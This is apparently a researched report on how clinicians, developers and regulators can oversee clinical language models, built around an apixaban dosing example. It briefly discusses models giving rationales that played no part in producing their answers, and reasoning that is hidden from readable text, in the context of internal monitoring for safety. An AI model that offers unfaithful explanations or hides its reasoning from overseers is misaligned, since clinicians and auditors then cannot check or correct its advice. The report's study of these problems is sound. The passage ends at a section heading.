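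Their main point is that a tool's accuracy helps patients only through what clinicians do with its output. In studies of "algorithm aversion", people reject advice from a system that outperforms them, especially when they are experts, have seen it make a mistake or find it opaque. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this could reverse the ranking of two tools. Suppose clinicians alone choose correctly for 80% of patients. A black box is right for 95%, but they follow it only half the time. An interpretable model is right for 90%, and they follow it nine times in ten. If they are as likely to follow bad advice as good, the results are:

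- Black box: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%
- Interpretable model: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89%

The result depends entirely on how often clinicians follow each tool's advice, and events since 2023 have weakened this part of the defence. The growth of OpenEvidence shows that clinicians have taken up opaque language models very quickly. With these tools, too much trust now seems at least as dangerous as too little. Excessive trust also makes a tool's accuracy a less reliable guide to patient outcomes, so the wider point holds. But no one has yet shown that clinicians would catch more errors if they could follow the model's workings.

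Hatherley and colleagues also argue that accuracy isn't always what clinicians most want. They cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious regions for them to judge. A pathologist in the second group may care more about why the system flagged a region than about how often it is right. They also cite Rudin's evidence that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may be smaller than critics assume.

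They think black boxes could bring substantial benefits to medicine, and object only to giving accuracy priority in every case. London's charge of "lethal prejudice" was likewise aimed at a blanket preference for interpretable models, and made an exception where there was concrete assurance that other benefits would offset the loss of accuracy. The two sides are therefore closer than that phrase suggests, and differ mostly over who has to produce the evidence.

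### Why no large language model meets Rudin's standard

Large language models are black boxes in Rudin's sense, and they lack the structural constraints that would help a clinician. A language model can draw on anything in its input, and it mixes those facts together instead of adding up a separate contribution from each. Nothing in its structure prevents it from recommending a higher dose of apixaban in response to a higher creatinine.

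Rudin's claim about accuracy is also less convincing for language models. It applies best to data already organized into meaningful entries, whereas a language model takes in free text. Rudin describes deep networks for images that are partly interpretable by design. They classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as a typical sparrow's head, and are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. But those networks choose from a fixed list of species, while a language model can produce any text.

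Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network computes its answers. Their explanations are still made after the fact, so Rudin's warning about imperfect copies applies to them. Unlike the explanations Rudin criticises, they are based on the network's internal activity, which researchers can change to see whether the answer changes as they predicted.

### Rewriting the model's activity as features

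The network's activity at each layer is a list of numbers for every token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a neuron, a single unit of the network, typically performs several seemingly unrelated functions rather than representing one idea. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

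A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to untangle this activity. It rewrites the list of numbers as a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one token. If h is the original activity, the calculation has three parts:

- Encoding: z = ReLU(W(h − b))
- Reconstruction: ĥ = Dz + b
- Loss: L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z(j)

Training sets the numbers in W, D and b. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so z contains only the strengths of the active features. Each column of D is one feature's direction, the pattern of activity that the feature stands for. The first part of the loss is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. The second part penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero.

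A toy example has only two numbers of activity, h = (3.1, 4.2), and three features. "Old age" has the direction (1, 0), "kidney disease" has (0, 1) and "bleeding risk" has (0.6, 0.8). Let b be zero and λ be 0.01. The autoencoder could describe h in either of these ways:

| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old age 3.1, kidney disease 4.2 | (3.1, 4.2) | 0 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
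| Bleeding risk 5.22 | (3.132, 4.176) | 0.0016 | 0.0522 | 0.0538 |

The second description has the lower loss, so training favours it. It is simpler to read, but it leaves out a small part of the activity. Real autoencoders have thousands or millions of features, and the activity they leave out may matter to the answer.

The features come without names, so a researcher or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label for it. A label such as "bleeding risk" would be a summary of those passages, and it could be wrong.

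Other methods give a coarser picture. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) maps roughly where five models store knowledge about patients' ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs, using several techniques, including removing whole layers to see what the model can no longer do. Such a map shows researchers where to look, but not how the patient's age led to a particular dose.

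### Tracing a diagnosis

To follow one answer, researchers also need to know how features affect each other. Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, draw this as an attribution graph, and applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The steps are:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It stands in for the model's neurons and reproduces what they compute, using 30 million features across all layers.
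2. For a single prompt, they measure the gap between this replacement and the real model and add it back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They copy the real model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, without explaining them.
3. They calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered the others and the chance of the next token.
4. They delete the weak links and group related features by hand.
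5. They suppress or boost a group of features in the real model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

One of their prompts described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

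The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active before the model produced its answer. Some of these features respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia". Pregnancy features contributed most to their activation, followed by blood pressure features, and the other findings contributed less. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of the condition, including the two most likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, a reasonable alternative diagnosis, were active at the same time.

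The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the real model. The features for preeclampsia's symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. The changed answer is better evidence than the changed features, because the intervention method automatically produces some effects on other features. It confirms that the preeclampsia features helped cause the original answer, but it does not confirm that the graph is complete, and Lindsey and colleagues call the graph a partial account.

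After answering, the model wrote that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, which agreed with what the researchers found inside it. The match was less clear in another case, in which a 45-year-old man had worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles and the model proposed asking about chest pain. Its written reasons covered heart failure and several acute heart conditions in a sensible clinical order. In the graph, the swollen ankles fed into features for heart failure, but the man's symptoms were only weakly linked to the features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The researchers could not tell whether the model had weighed the two diagnoses or simply favored a life-threatening one.

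The same method could in principle explain the wrong dose of apixaban. If the features for old age led straight to "2.5" and those for weight and creatinine had no effect, the model treated one criterion as enough. If features tied to a line in the system prompt had the most influence on the answer, the hospital would know to rewrite that line. An investigator could learn some of this more easily by changing the patient's age to 70, or deleting the line, and asking again several times. A graph is most useful when nobody has guessed the cause, because researchers can find links in it that they had not thought to test.

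### Removing unwanted signals from a clinical model

Researchers can also use features to change a model. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, studied ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, two small language models that read clinical notes but do not write advice. The models used intensive-care discharge notes to predict whether a patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The 49,832 notes came from one hospital, and about 1,830 of the stays were followed by such a death. A model trained on these notes may learn from their layout, such as line breaks or the placeholders that replace names, and then fail where staff write notes differently.

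Mu and Chen trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 features, of which 64 could be active for any one token. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled each feature three times, using the ten passages that activated it most. They suppressed a feature only if Gemini classed it as a formatting or anonymisation artefact unrelated to death all three times. They did this by subtracting the feature's direction, multiplied by its strength, from the model's activity. Everything else passed through unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder had failed to capture. They then trained the later layers on the cleaned activity.

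Clinical-Longformer's F1 score, which combines the share of deaths a model predicts with the share of its death predictions that are correct, rose from 0.20 to 0.32 in the best case. GPT-4 also scored 0.32 without any training on the task. The probability that ClinicalBERT ranked a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived rose from 0.83 to 0.86 at best. When the researchers instead blocked an equal number of features related to death, performance fell, which suggests that the labels broadly separated useful features from useless ones.

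The gains were uneven across the eight combinations of model, layer and autoencoder in the main comparison with ordinary training. At a fixed cut-off of 50% predicted risk, the improvement in F1 was statistically significant in five. When the researchers chose the best cut-off for each model, none of the eight improvements was significant. The predicted probabilities became more accurate in seven combinations but remained poor. The lowest average squared error was about 0.05, while a model that gave every patient the average risk of 3.6% would have an error of about 0.035. Deleting the artefacts from the text before training worked almost as well in some settings. Mu and Chen describe the method as a research tool that is not ready for clinical use.

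Their list of influential features also gives reason for caution about the labels, which no clinician checked. Palliative care raised the predicted risk of death and walking independently lowered it, as a doctor would expect. But one of the features that raised the predicted risk most was labelled as a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds, which is a healthy finding. Another is labelled in the main results as a worsening of chronic lung disease, but its sample passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which reads more like standard advice on when to call the surgeon. If so, a clinician who relied on the label would mistake the model's response to a stock phrase for a response to lung disease.

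### Where the method stands in late 2026

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those successes, and even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model did. Failing to find a fault in a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

The work is also slow. A trained person could usually grasp the overall picture in a graph within one to two hours, and testing it could take longer. The assistant at Saint-Luc in Brussels held 14,910 conversations in five months. Reading one graph per conversation would take 14,910 to 29,820 hours, or roughly nine to eighteen years of full-time work for one person, and each graph would explain a single token of a single answer. A treating clinician has a minute or two, and nothing in this work gives them a tool to use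 at the bedside. Lindsey and colleagues also warn against taking the preeclampsia case as a sign that anyone can trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

Two leading teams have since moved away from the goal of explaining whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team once aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and now puts more effort into work that could improve safety within 18 months. This work includes monitoring a model's internal activity for problems that don't show in its text and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

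One of Lindsey's reasons is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If clinical models develop in the same way, the text a clinician or investigator can read will show less of how the model reached its advice, which strengthens the case for examining its internal workings.

The tools are still improving. Anthropic was still using sparse autoencoders in mid-2026, according to the June edition of its *Circuits Updates* (2026). The October edition describes a new version of a "lens", a calculation that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Such a readout might one day show an investigator that the concept "preeclampsia" was active, but it would not by itself show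 that the concept caused the answer.

Some researchers are much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, says people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and so can study a network without first training an autoencoder. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the work interested OpenAI's chief executive during talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. If Cammarata is right, researchers could avoid the errors that autoencoders introduce, but they would still have to work out how a vast number of neurons combined to produce a particular patient's dose.

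For now, these methods are mainly useful to developers, and to auditors with access to a model's internals. A hospital that uses a closed model can't apply them itself. Even Saint-Luc, with its open-weight model, would need an autoencoder or transcoder that fits that model, labels that clinicians had checked, and someone with time to trace an answer.

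## The view that clinicians need reasons they can weigh

A clinician who can't trace the arithmetic behind a dose of 2.5 mg can still ask why the patient should have it. Those who make explainability the main condition of oversight think this question matters most, because the clinician will have to answer it too. The patient or the pharmacist who fills the prescription may ask, and saying that the computer advised the dose doesn't explain why the patient should have it.

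The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose members license US physicians, says in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that a physician who follows an AI system's advice should be ready to give a rationale. Following the advice without one may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the advice should document the reason.

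Patients also have a claim to reasons. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that doctors and patients can share a decision only if the doctor can justify it to the patient, meaning that the decision fits the patient's values and the patient can see that it does. In the apixaban case, the rationale for the lower dose was that it was "safer", which accounts for the risk of bleeding but not the risk of stroke. A patient who fears a stroke more than a bleed could object to that reason, but could not do so if the output were only "2.5 mg".

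Clinicians already expect reasons they can check from each other. A pharmacist who queries a reduced dose expects a reply like "she is 82 and her creatinine is 1.6", and can look up both numbers. *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care*, from 2019, concedes that human thinking is about as opaque as an AI model's. But a colleague with doubts can ask a human to justify a conclusion, and no design framework at the time gave AI systems a similar relationship with their users. Language models partly close that gap because users can ask them follow-up questions. However, the reply is newly generated text, and the reason it gives may have played no part in producing the original answer.

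Reasons also make advice easier to check. Given only "2.5 mg", the clinician has to find the dosing rule and work out the dose. If the rationale includes kidney function, the clinician can go straight to the creatinine and compare the patient's 1.2 with the label's threshold of 1.5. This saves little work for a drug with a three-part rule, but much more when the advice depends on a dozen facts scattered through a long record.

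### Who holds the view

The best-known version of this position is in *AI4People* (2018), by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues. The paper takes the four traditional principles of medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly) and adds a fifth for AI, "explicability", which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

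*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams, 2023) supports the addition with an example adapted from a real model. The model predicts which patients with pneumonia will die, and it has learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma in its training data did die less often, because hospitals had sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to admit would send some of the most vulnerable patients home. Most doctors would notice this mistake, but Adams is concerned about other mistakes that nobody can see.

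Critics reply that clinicians often can't say what really led to their own decisions. Adams answers that other people can still explain those decisions from the clinician's social setting, such as the norms absorbed in training, and that AI models have no reliable link to such norms. This argument applies less clearly to language models, which learn from the guidelines and textbooks that express those norms. Still, nobody can tell from a model's output alone whether the norms influenced it.

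Some practising physicians share the worry. In *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) count explainability among the challenges to adopting such systems responsibly. Their group includes kidney and intensive care specialists from Ghent University Hospital. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) argue that explainability is a medical, legal and ethical issue as well as a technical one.

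Among professional bodies, the American Medical Association (AMA) has taken the strongest position in favor of explainability. Robeznieks (2025), in *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*, reports that its delegates adopted a policy that clinical AI tools should be explainable and come with safety and efficacy data, with rare and justified exceptions. A qualified human must be able to interpret the explanation and act on it, and an independent body, not the developer, should judge whether a tool counts as explainable. The delegates also said that explainability cannot replace clinical trials. According to the AMA's announcement, the report behind the policy warned that an unexplained output takes the clinician's training and expertise out of the decision. The American College of Physicians takes the weaker position that AI should complement, not supplant, physicians' "logic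 and decision making" (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care*).

Ethicists are divided over whether clinical AI must be explainable. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, reviewed 44 papers that took a position. Seventeen described explainability as a requirement and 27 did not, although ten of the 27 described it as potentially necessary in some contexts, such as when the risks are high. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, found no consensus in 34 publications and no trend over time.

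Blackman and Veerapen also object that many arguments for explainability treat consulting an AI tool as relying on it alone. A clinician who has also examined the patient and read the test results may be able to justify a decision even though one source of advice was opaque. This objection holds for a tool that adds one opinion to several. It is less reassuring when clinicians ask about fields outside their own, as OpenEvidence's users often do, because they then have less to compare with the model's answer.

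### Six ways to explain a dose

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) separates local explanations, which concern one particular output, from the study of a model's inner workings. A clinician who asks "why 2.5 mg?" wants a local explanation, and software can offer several kinds.

The most familiar kind of explanation is the written rationale, which the model generates like any other text when the user or the system prompt asks for reasons. If the answer gives the dose first, the model produced the dose before it wrote the reasons, so the written reasons can't have influenced it. A rationale can offer considerations in favour of the advice, but it can't show that the model relied on them, and the same model might write an equally fluent case for a different dose.

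A chain of thought comes before the answer, so its steps can affect the dose. For this patient it might read: age 82 meets one criterion, weight 70 kg does not meet the second, and creatinine 1.2 is raised and meets the third, so the patient meets two and should have 2.5 mg. A clinician can see that the step about creatinine is false. The chain shows steps that could lead to this advice, but it does not show whether the model's answer depended on them. Mesinovic and colleagues warn that these explanations often lack a factual basis and are susceptible to bias.

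With retrieval, the software can attach the passages it gave the model to the statements they are meant to support, so the clinician knows where to check them. In the apixaban case, the clinician could go straight to the label. But a citation can't show that the passage produced the advice, or even that the model applied it correctly. A model without retrieval may also write a reference from memory, and the source may not exist.

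A link also doesn't show how good the evidence is, since a small study and a large trial look the same in a list of references. The AMA's science council addressed this problem in *Framework to Convey Evidence-Based Medicine in AI Tools* (2026). Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the AMA now wants standards for how decision support tools attribute and evaluate evidence.

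Attribution scores instead measure how much each part of the input affected the output. One simple method removes a fact, runs the model again and measures the change in the probability of its answer. In an invented example, the model gives "2.5" a probability of 73% with the full question, 30% without the age and 70% without the creatinine. Age then scores 43 points and creatinine 3, which would cast doubt on a rationale that gave kidney function as much weight as age. Mesinovic and colleagues doubt that attribution methods built for other kinds of model work well on language models.

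Even accurate scores can hide the error that matters here. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar, in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, point out that such methods try to isolate the effect of each fact, although facts often act in combination. SHAP, a popular method, deals with this by adding the facts in every possible order and averaging the change that each one makes. Take a different patient, who meets all three of the label's criteria, and compare two systems:

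- The first applies the label correctly and halves the dose for two criteria. Whichever fact comes second changes the dose. Each fact comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each scores 1/3.
- The second wrongly halves the dose for a single criterion. Whichever fact comes first changes the dose. Each fact comes first in two of the six orders, so each again scores 1/3.

Both rules give this patient the same score, so a clinician looking at this patient could not tell the correct rule from the dangerous one. The scores would differ only for other patients, such as the 82-year-old who meets one criterion.

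A counterfactual test changes one detail of a question to see whether the model's advice changes. For example, someone raises the creatinine from 1.2 to 1.6, leaves the rest of the question alone, and sends it several times, since answers vary by chance. At 1.6 the patient would meet two criteria and 2.5 mg would be correct. If the model recommends 2.5 mg at both values, the creatinine did not affect the recommended dose when it should have. Imrie and colleagues note that this method requires only the ability to query the system. They also warn that more than one counterfactual can change the output. Lowering the age to 79 or deleting a note about a fall might also change the advice, so finding one change that does so doesn't rule out other influences. A clinician can also ask the model "what if the creatinine were 1.6?", but unless the software reruns the original question with that value,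 the reply is only a prediction of what the model would have advised.

The last kind, a stated confidence, hardly explains anything, but in its 2025 policy the AMA asks developers to disclose it. The model may write "90% confident", or the software may calculate a figure from token probabilities or from how often repeated answers agree. The figure tells the clinician how often such advice is right only if someone has compared it with actual results. In the earlier example, the model had a 73% chance of writing "2.5", but 2.5 mg was not the labelled dose for that patient. Even if 90 of every 100 answers marked 90% confident are right, the clinician can't tell which ten are wrong.

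### Understanding the model and checking the advice

Arguments for explainability often do not distinguish between two ways a clinician might use the reason given for a model's advice. The clinician might use it to learn how the model works, or might compare it with the patient's chart, the drug label or a guideline to decide whether the advice is sound.

A rationale can help a clinician check a recommendation even when it misdescribes how the model reached it. Suppose the model in the apixaban case responded only to the patient's age, so its remark about the kidneys did not explain the dose it recommended. The clinician looks up the creatinine, finds it below the threshold, checks the other criteria and prescribes 5 mg, correcting the error but misunderstanding its cause.

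An engineer can also know what a model does without knowing whether it is right. For example, the engineer might establish that the model halves the dose for everyone over 80, but would need the drug's label to see that this is wrong.

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* makes a similar distinction between explanatory reasons, which concern why someone acted, and justificatory reasons, which concern whether the act was right. It argues that patients need justification and, like London, gives aspirin as a case where evidence of benefit was enough. This weakens the case for explaining a network's internals to a ward doctor, but clinicians still need reasons about the patient. A trial can show that apixaban prevents strokes on average, but somebody has to establish how many of the label's criteria a particular patient meets.

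Confusing the two uses leads people to test for and require the wrong thing. Mesinovic and colleagues suggest a "faithfulness metric" that would check whether a model's explanation for choosing a blood pressure drug agrees with clinical guidelines. Agreement would be evidence that the advice is sound, but not that the explanation is faithful in the usual sense, because a model could pick the drug for a bad reason and then describe the guideline correctly.

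In its guidance, the FSMB expects the physician to offer "a reasonable interpretation of how the AI arrived at a particular output", even for a black box, and to say why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care. The physician can meet the second demand by citing the label. For a language model, answers to the first would mostly be guesswork, and a board that enforced it strictly would reward confident guesses. In its 2025 policy, the AMA similarly asked for explanations of how a device arrived at its output. Its 2026 additions on the sources and grading of evidence are more useful to someone checking the advice. The FDA's test for decision support software also depends on whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

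Understanding the model is still worth the effort, especially for developers and hospitals. Someone who discovers that a pneumonia model treats asthma as lowering a patient's risk can protect every later patient, rather than only the one whose bad prediction a doctor catches.

Clinicians also can't check every recommendation against a reference. The drug label, for example, doesn't settle whether the woman in Landon and colleagues' study should restart apixaban after her bleeding ulcer. The clinician has to weigh the risk of another bleed against the risk of a clot. The model's reasons may be useful here even if they reveal nothing about how it works, because they might include a risk the clinician had overlooked or leave out one the clinician knows about. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* similarly describes explanations as critical in low- and middle-income countries, because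 clinicians there often lack the confirmatory tests and specialist opinions that colleagues elsewhere would use to check a doubtful output.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians seem more interested in using the advice well than in understanding the model. Mingels (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews about decision support systems with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing work. The information clinicians needed varied with their role and the clinical situation. For the apixaban assistant, an expert might report its accuracy on a set of dosing questions, while a clinician might prefer a reminder to confirm weight and creatinine before accepting a reduced dose.

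The clinicians also learned about the systems by experimenting with them, and valued outputs that gave them new insight into a case. They largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, yet reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertain or wrong outputs. Sixteen interviews in one country can't show how common these views are, but they suggest that a vendor could publish extensive technical detail and still not give clinicians the information they wanted.

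The Norwegian survey in *Is accuracy enough?* included 64 staff and 129 patients in clinical neurophysiology, the field that tests nerve and brain function. In free-text comments, both groups said their trust depended on documented performance, good training data and agreement with the clinician's judgment, but they also mentioned being able to understand how a system reaches its conclusions. Half of the patients worried that staff would not understand the AI well enough, and 65% worried that staff would rely on it too much. Only 11% of the invited patients replied, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Neither study tested whether the information people asked for would help them reject a wrong dose, which would require a trial.

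A good explanation also depends on who receives it. Imrie and colleagues list typical questions for five groups. For example, developers ask whether the facts a model uses make sense, clinicians ask which earlier patients resemble this one, and patients ask what they could change to alter the prediction. In the apixaban case, "one criterion of three, so 5 mg" is enough for a pharmacist. The patient needs to hear that the lower dose is for people who also weigh less or have a higher creatinine, and that half the dose may give less protection against stroke. A developer would learn more from several hundred altered questions showing that the dose changed at age 80 regardless of the other numbers.

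An explanation written for one group can do harm when given to another. A pharmacist might find it useful to know that, under the label, this patient's dose would be halved at a weight of 60 kg, but a patient could take this as advice to lose ten kilograms. Mesinovic and colleagues hope that language models will quickly and cheaply tailor explanations to each patient's level of literacy. But each version is new text that may be wrong, and a simplified one such as "people over 80 take the lower dose" would repeat the original mistake in words that the patient finds easier to believe.

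## The view that developers must disclose how a system was built and tested

A hospital chooses the product, and often part of its system prompt and the documents it can search, before any clinician asks it about a drug such as apixaban. People who make transparency the main condition of oversight start from these choices and argue that a hospital can't judge whether a system suits its patients unless the developer discloses the training data, the tests, the known limits and the version on sale.

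An invented example shows what is at stake. A vendor reports that its assistant gives the labelled dose of apixaban for 96% of patients. The assistant is right for 98% of patients under 80 and for 80% of older ones, and only a tenth of the patients in the vendor's test were 80 or over:

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.2%

At a hospital where half the patients who need the drug are 80 or over, the result would be:

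0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 80% = 89%

The error rate nearly triples, from 3.8% to 11%. A purchaser who knew the results by age could calculate this increase before signing the contract. Otherwise, clinicians would discover the problem only after many wrong doses, and only if someone was counting them.

Disclosure can help a purchaser keep an unsuitable system away from every patient, whereas a clinician can only reject its bad answers one at a time. Vendors can also share their test results now, even though nobody can trace how a large language model gets from a patient's chart to a recommended dose.

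Those results apply only to the system the vendor tested. In the kidney study by Yeh and colleagues, the models' advice depended heavily on the system prompt, so a hospital that writes its own prompt can't assume the vendor's results still apply. If the vendor keeps the tested prompt secret, the hospital can't compare the two prompts.

### Model cards and reporting checklists

Model cards, which Google researchers introduced in 2019, are short documents that describe a model's purpose, version, data, test results and limits in a standard format. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends them for healthcare AI, along with datasheets, which do the same for datasets. It asks clinical developers to add the demographics and other illnesses of the patients in the training data, the criteria for including those patients, the intended care settings and the known limitations.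 It also asks developers to check, before any clinical trial, how performance differs between patient groups, between older and newer data and, where feasible, between hospitals.

An accurate model card can still mislead a purchaser if it omits the number of cases behind a result. Suppose a dosing assistant made no mistakes on patients over 80, but the test included only 12 of them. An assistant that gets 22% of these patients' doses wrong would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so the purchaser can't confidently rule out an error rate of one in five. If the test had included 300 such patients, a perfect score would be unlikely for an assistant with an error rate much above 1%.

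Language models are harder to describe in a model card than older tools. A sepsis score performs one task, so its developer can report how accurately it does so. Clinicians can ask a language model almost anything, and no list of tests covers more than a small part of what they ask. A purchaser who reads that a model had excellent results on diagnosis still knows little about how accurately it answers questions about apixaban doses.

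The model is also only one part of the product. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that in some systems, software alters a question before it reaches the model or filters the answer afterwards. A card for the underlying model leaves out these steps and the hospital's own system prompt.

TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist for researchers who publish studies of language models in medicine. Gallifant and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of these, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to all categories of study. Whether the others apply depends on the model's task and on what the researchers did, such as building a new model or testing an existing one. Among other things, researchers should report the model's version, the date of its latest training data, the prompts, settings such as temperature, and how people judged the outputs.

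With these details, a hospital can judge whether a study applies to the product it is considering. The date of the training data, for instance, shows whether the model could have learned from the April 2025 revision of the Eliquis label. But researchers who test a commercial model through the vendor's service can't report training data they have never seen. A complete checklist also doesn't mean that the model performed well, and a vendor can sell a dosing assistant that nobody has studied.

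### Weights and training data

A developer can go further and release the model's weights. A hospital can then test a fixed version on as many of its own cases as it likes. But the weights don't reveal the training texts, and the developer may not publish test results or warn about drugs the model gets wrong. Hohensinner and colleagues describe models ranging from fully open to entirely closed, with many developers disclosing only some parts, so a purchaser has to ask what the developer of an "open" model has disclosed.

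Data provenance records, which describe where data came from and how people or software processed them, would fill part of this gap. For a language model, they would cover the original training text and the later examples and ratings of good answers. If a developer could trace a harmful pattern in the model's answers to particular sources, it could mark those sources before training the next version. Leading developers keep the origins of their data secret, which Hohensinner and colleagues attribute to commercial motives.

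Even a complete record would be hard to use. FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training models, contains up to 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 85,000 years to read it without a break. An auditor would have to search it by computer, and might find thousands of pages with the claim that everyone over 80 takes the reduced dose of apixaban. That would suggest a cause for the model's error but not prove it, because the model's weights contain no link to those pages.

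The record may also have gaps that the developer can't fill. People edit sources, and the earlier versions may disappear. Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. If the first model's developer kept its sources secret, the second developer can't document them.

Provenance is much easier to record for the documents a retrieval system searches. A pharmacist could check in minutes which revision of the Eliquis label the collection contains.

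### Thirty-one facts about each predictive tool

The United States made this kind of disclosure compulsory for many clinical tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In ONC's latest survey, from 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians reported having a certified record system, according to the Federal Register (2025). A requirement for certified software could therefore affect nearly every American hospital.

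ONC (2024) published the final version of a rule called HTI-1 in January 2024. The department wanted clinical users to have a consistent set of basic information for judging whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe, as Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reported. From 1 January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give its users access to 31 source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises what they covered:

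- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it was meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers also had to disclose publicly how they managed risk, and the software had to let selected users write or revise these attributes. A hospital could thus add results from its own tests. For a dosing assistant, the attributes might have shown that the developer validated it at two university hospitals with few patients over 80. They would not have explained why the assistant recommended a particular dose, and HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy.

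### How far the requirement reached language models

HTI-1 defined predictive tools broadly. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition, which covers technology that supports decisions by using relationships learned from training data to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A language model that recommends 2.5 mg of apixaban fits this definition. ONC later referred to "predictive or generative AI" when discussing the benefits it had expected from disclosure.

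Developers had to provide the attributes only for tools they supplied as part of certified software, as the law firm Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. The requirement did not cover a chatbot that a clinician opened in a web browser. ONC had proposed requiring certified software to indicate clearly when attributes for another company's tool were unavailable, but it left this out of the final HTI-1 rule, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*.

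OpenEvidence and OpenAI do not make record systems, and their recent connections to patient charts date from the last months of 2026. Connecting such a tool to a certified record system probably would not, by itself, have required anyone to provide the attributes. A record vendor that built its own assistant on another company's closed model had to provide them, but it could hardly describe training data that the other company kept secret.

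Nobody seems to have published a count of the generative tools for which developers supplied attributes. ONC estimated HTI-1's benefits using two examples, detecting sepsis and predicting hospital admissions that good outpatient care might prevent. Both are typical uses of conventional risk scores. HTI-1 is therefore mainly a test of disclosure for those scores, and any lesson for language models is indirect.

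### Why the government removed the requirement

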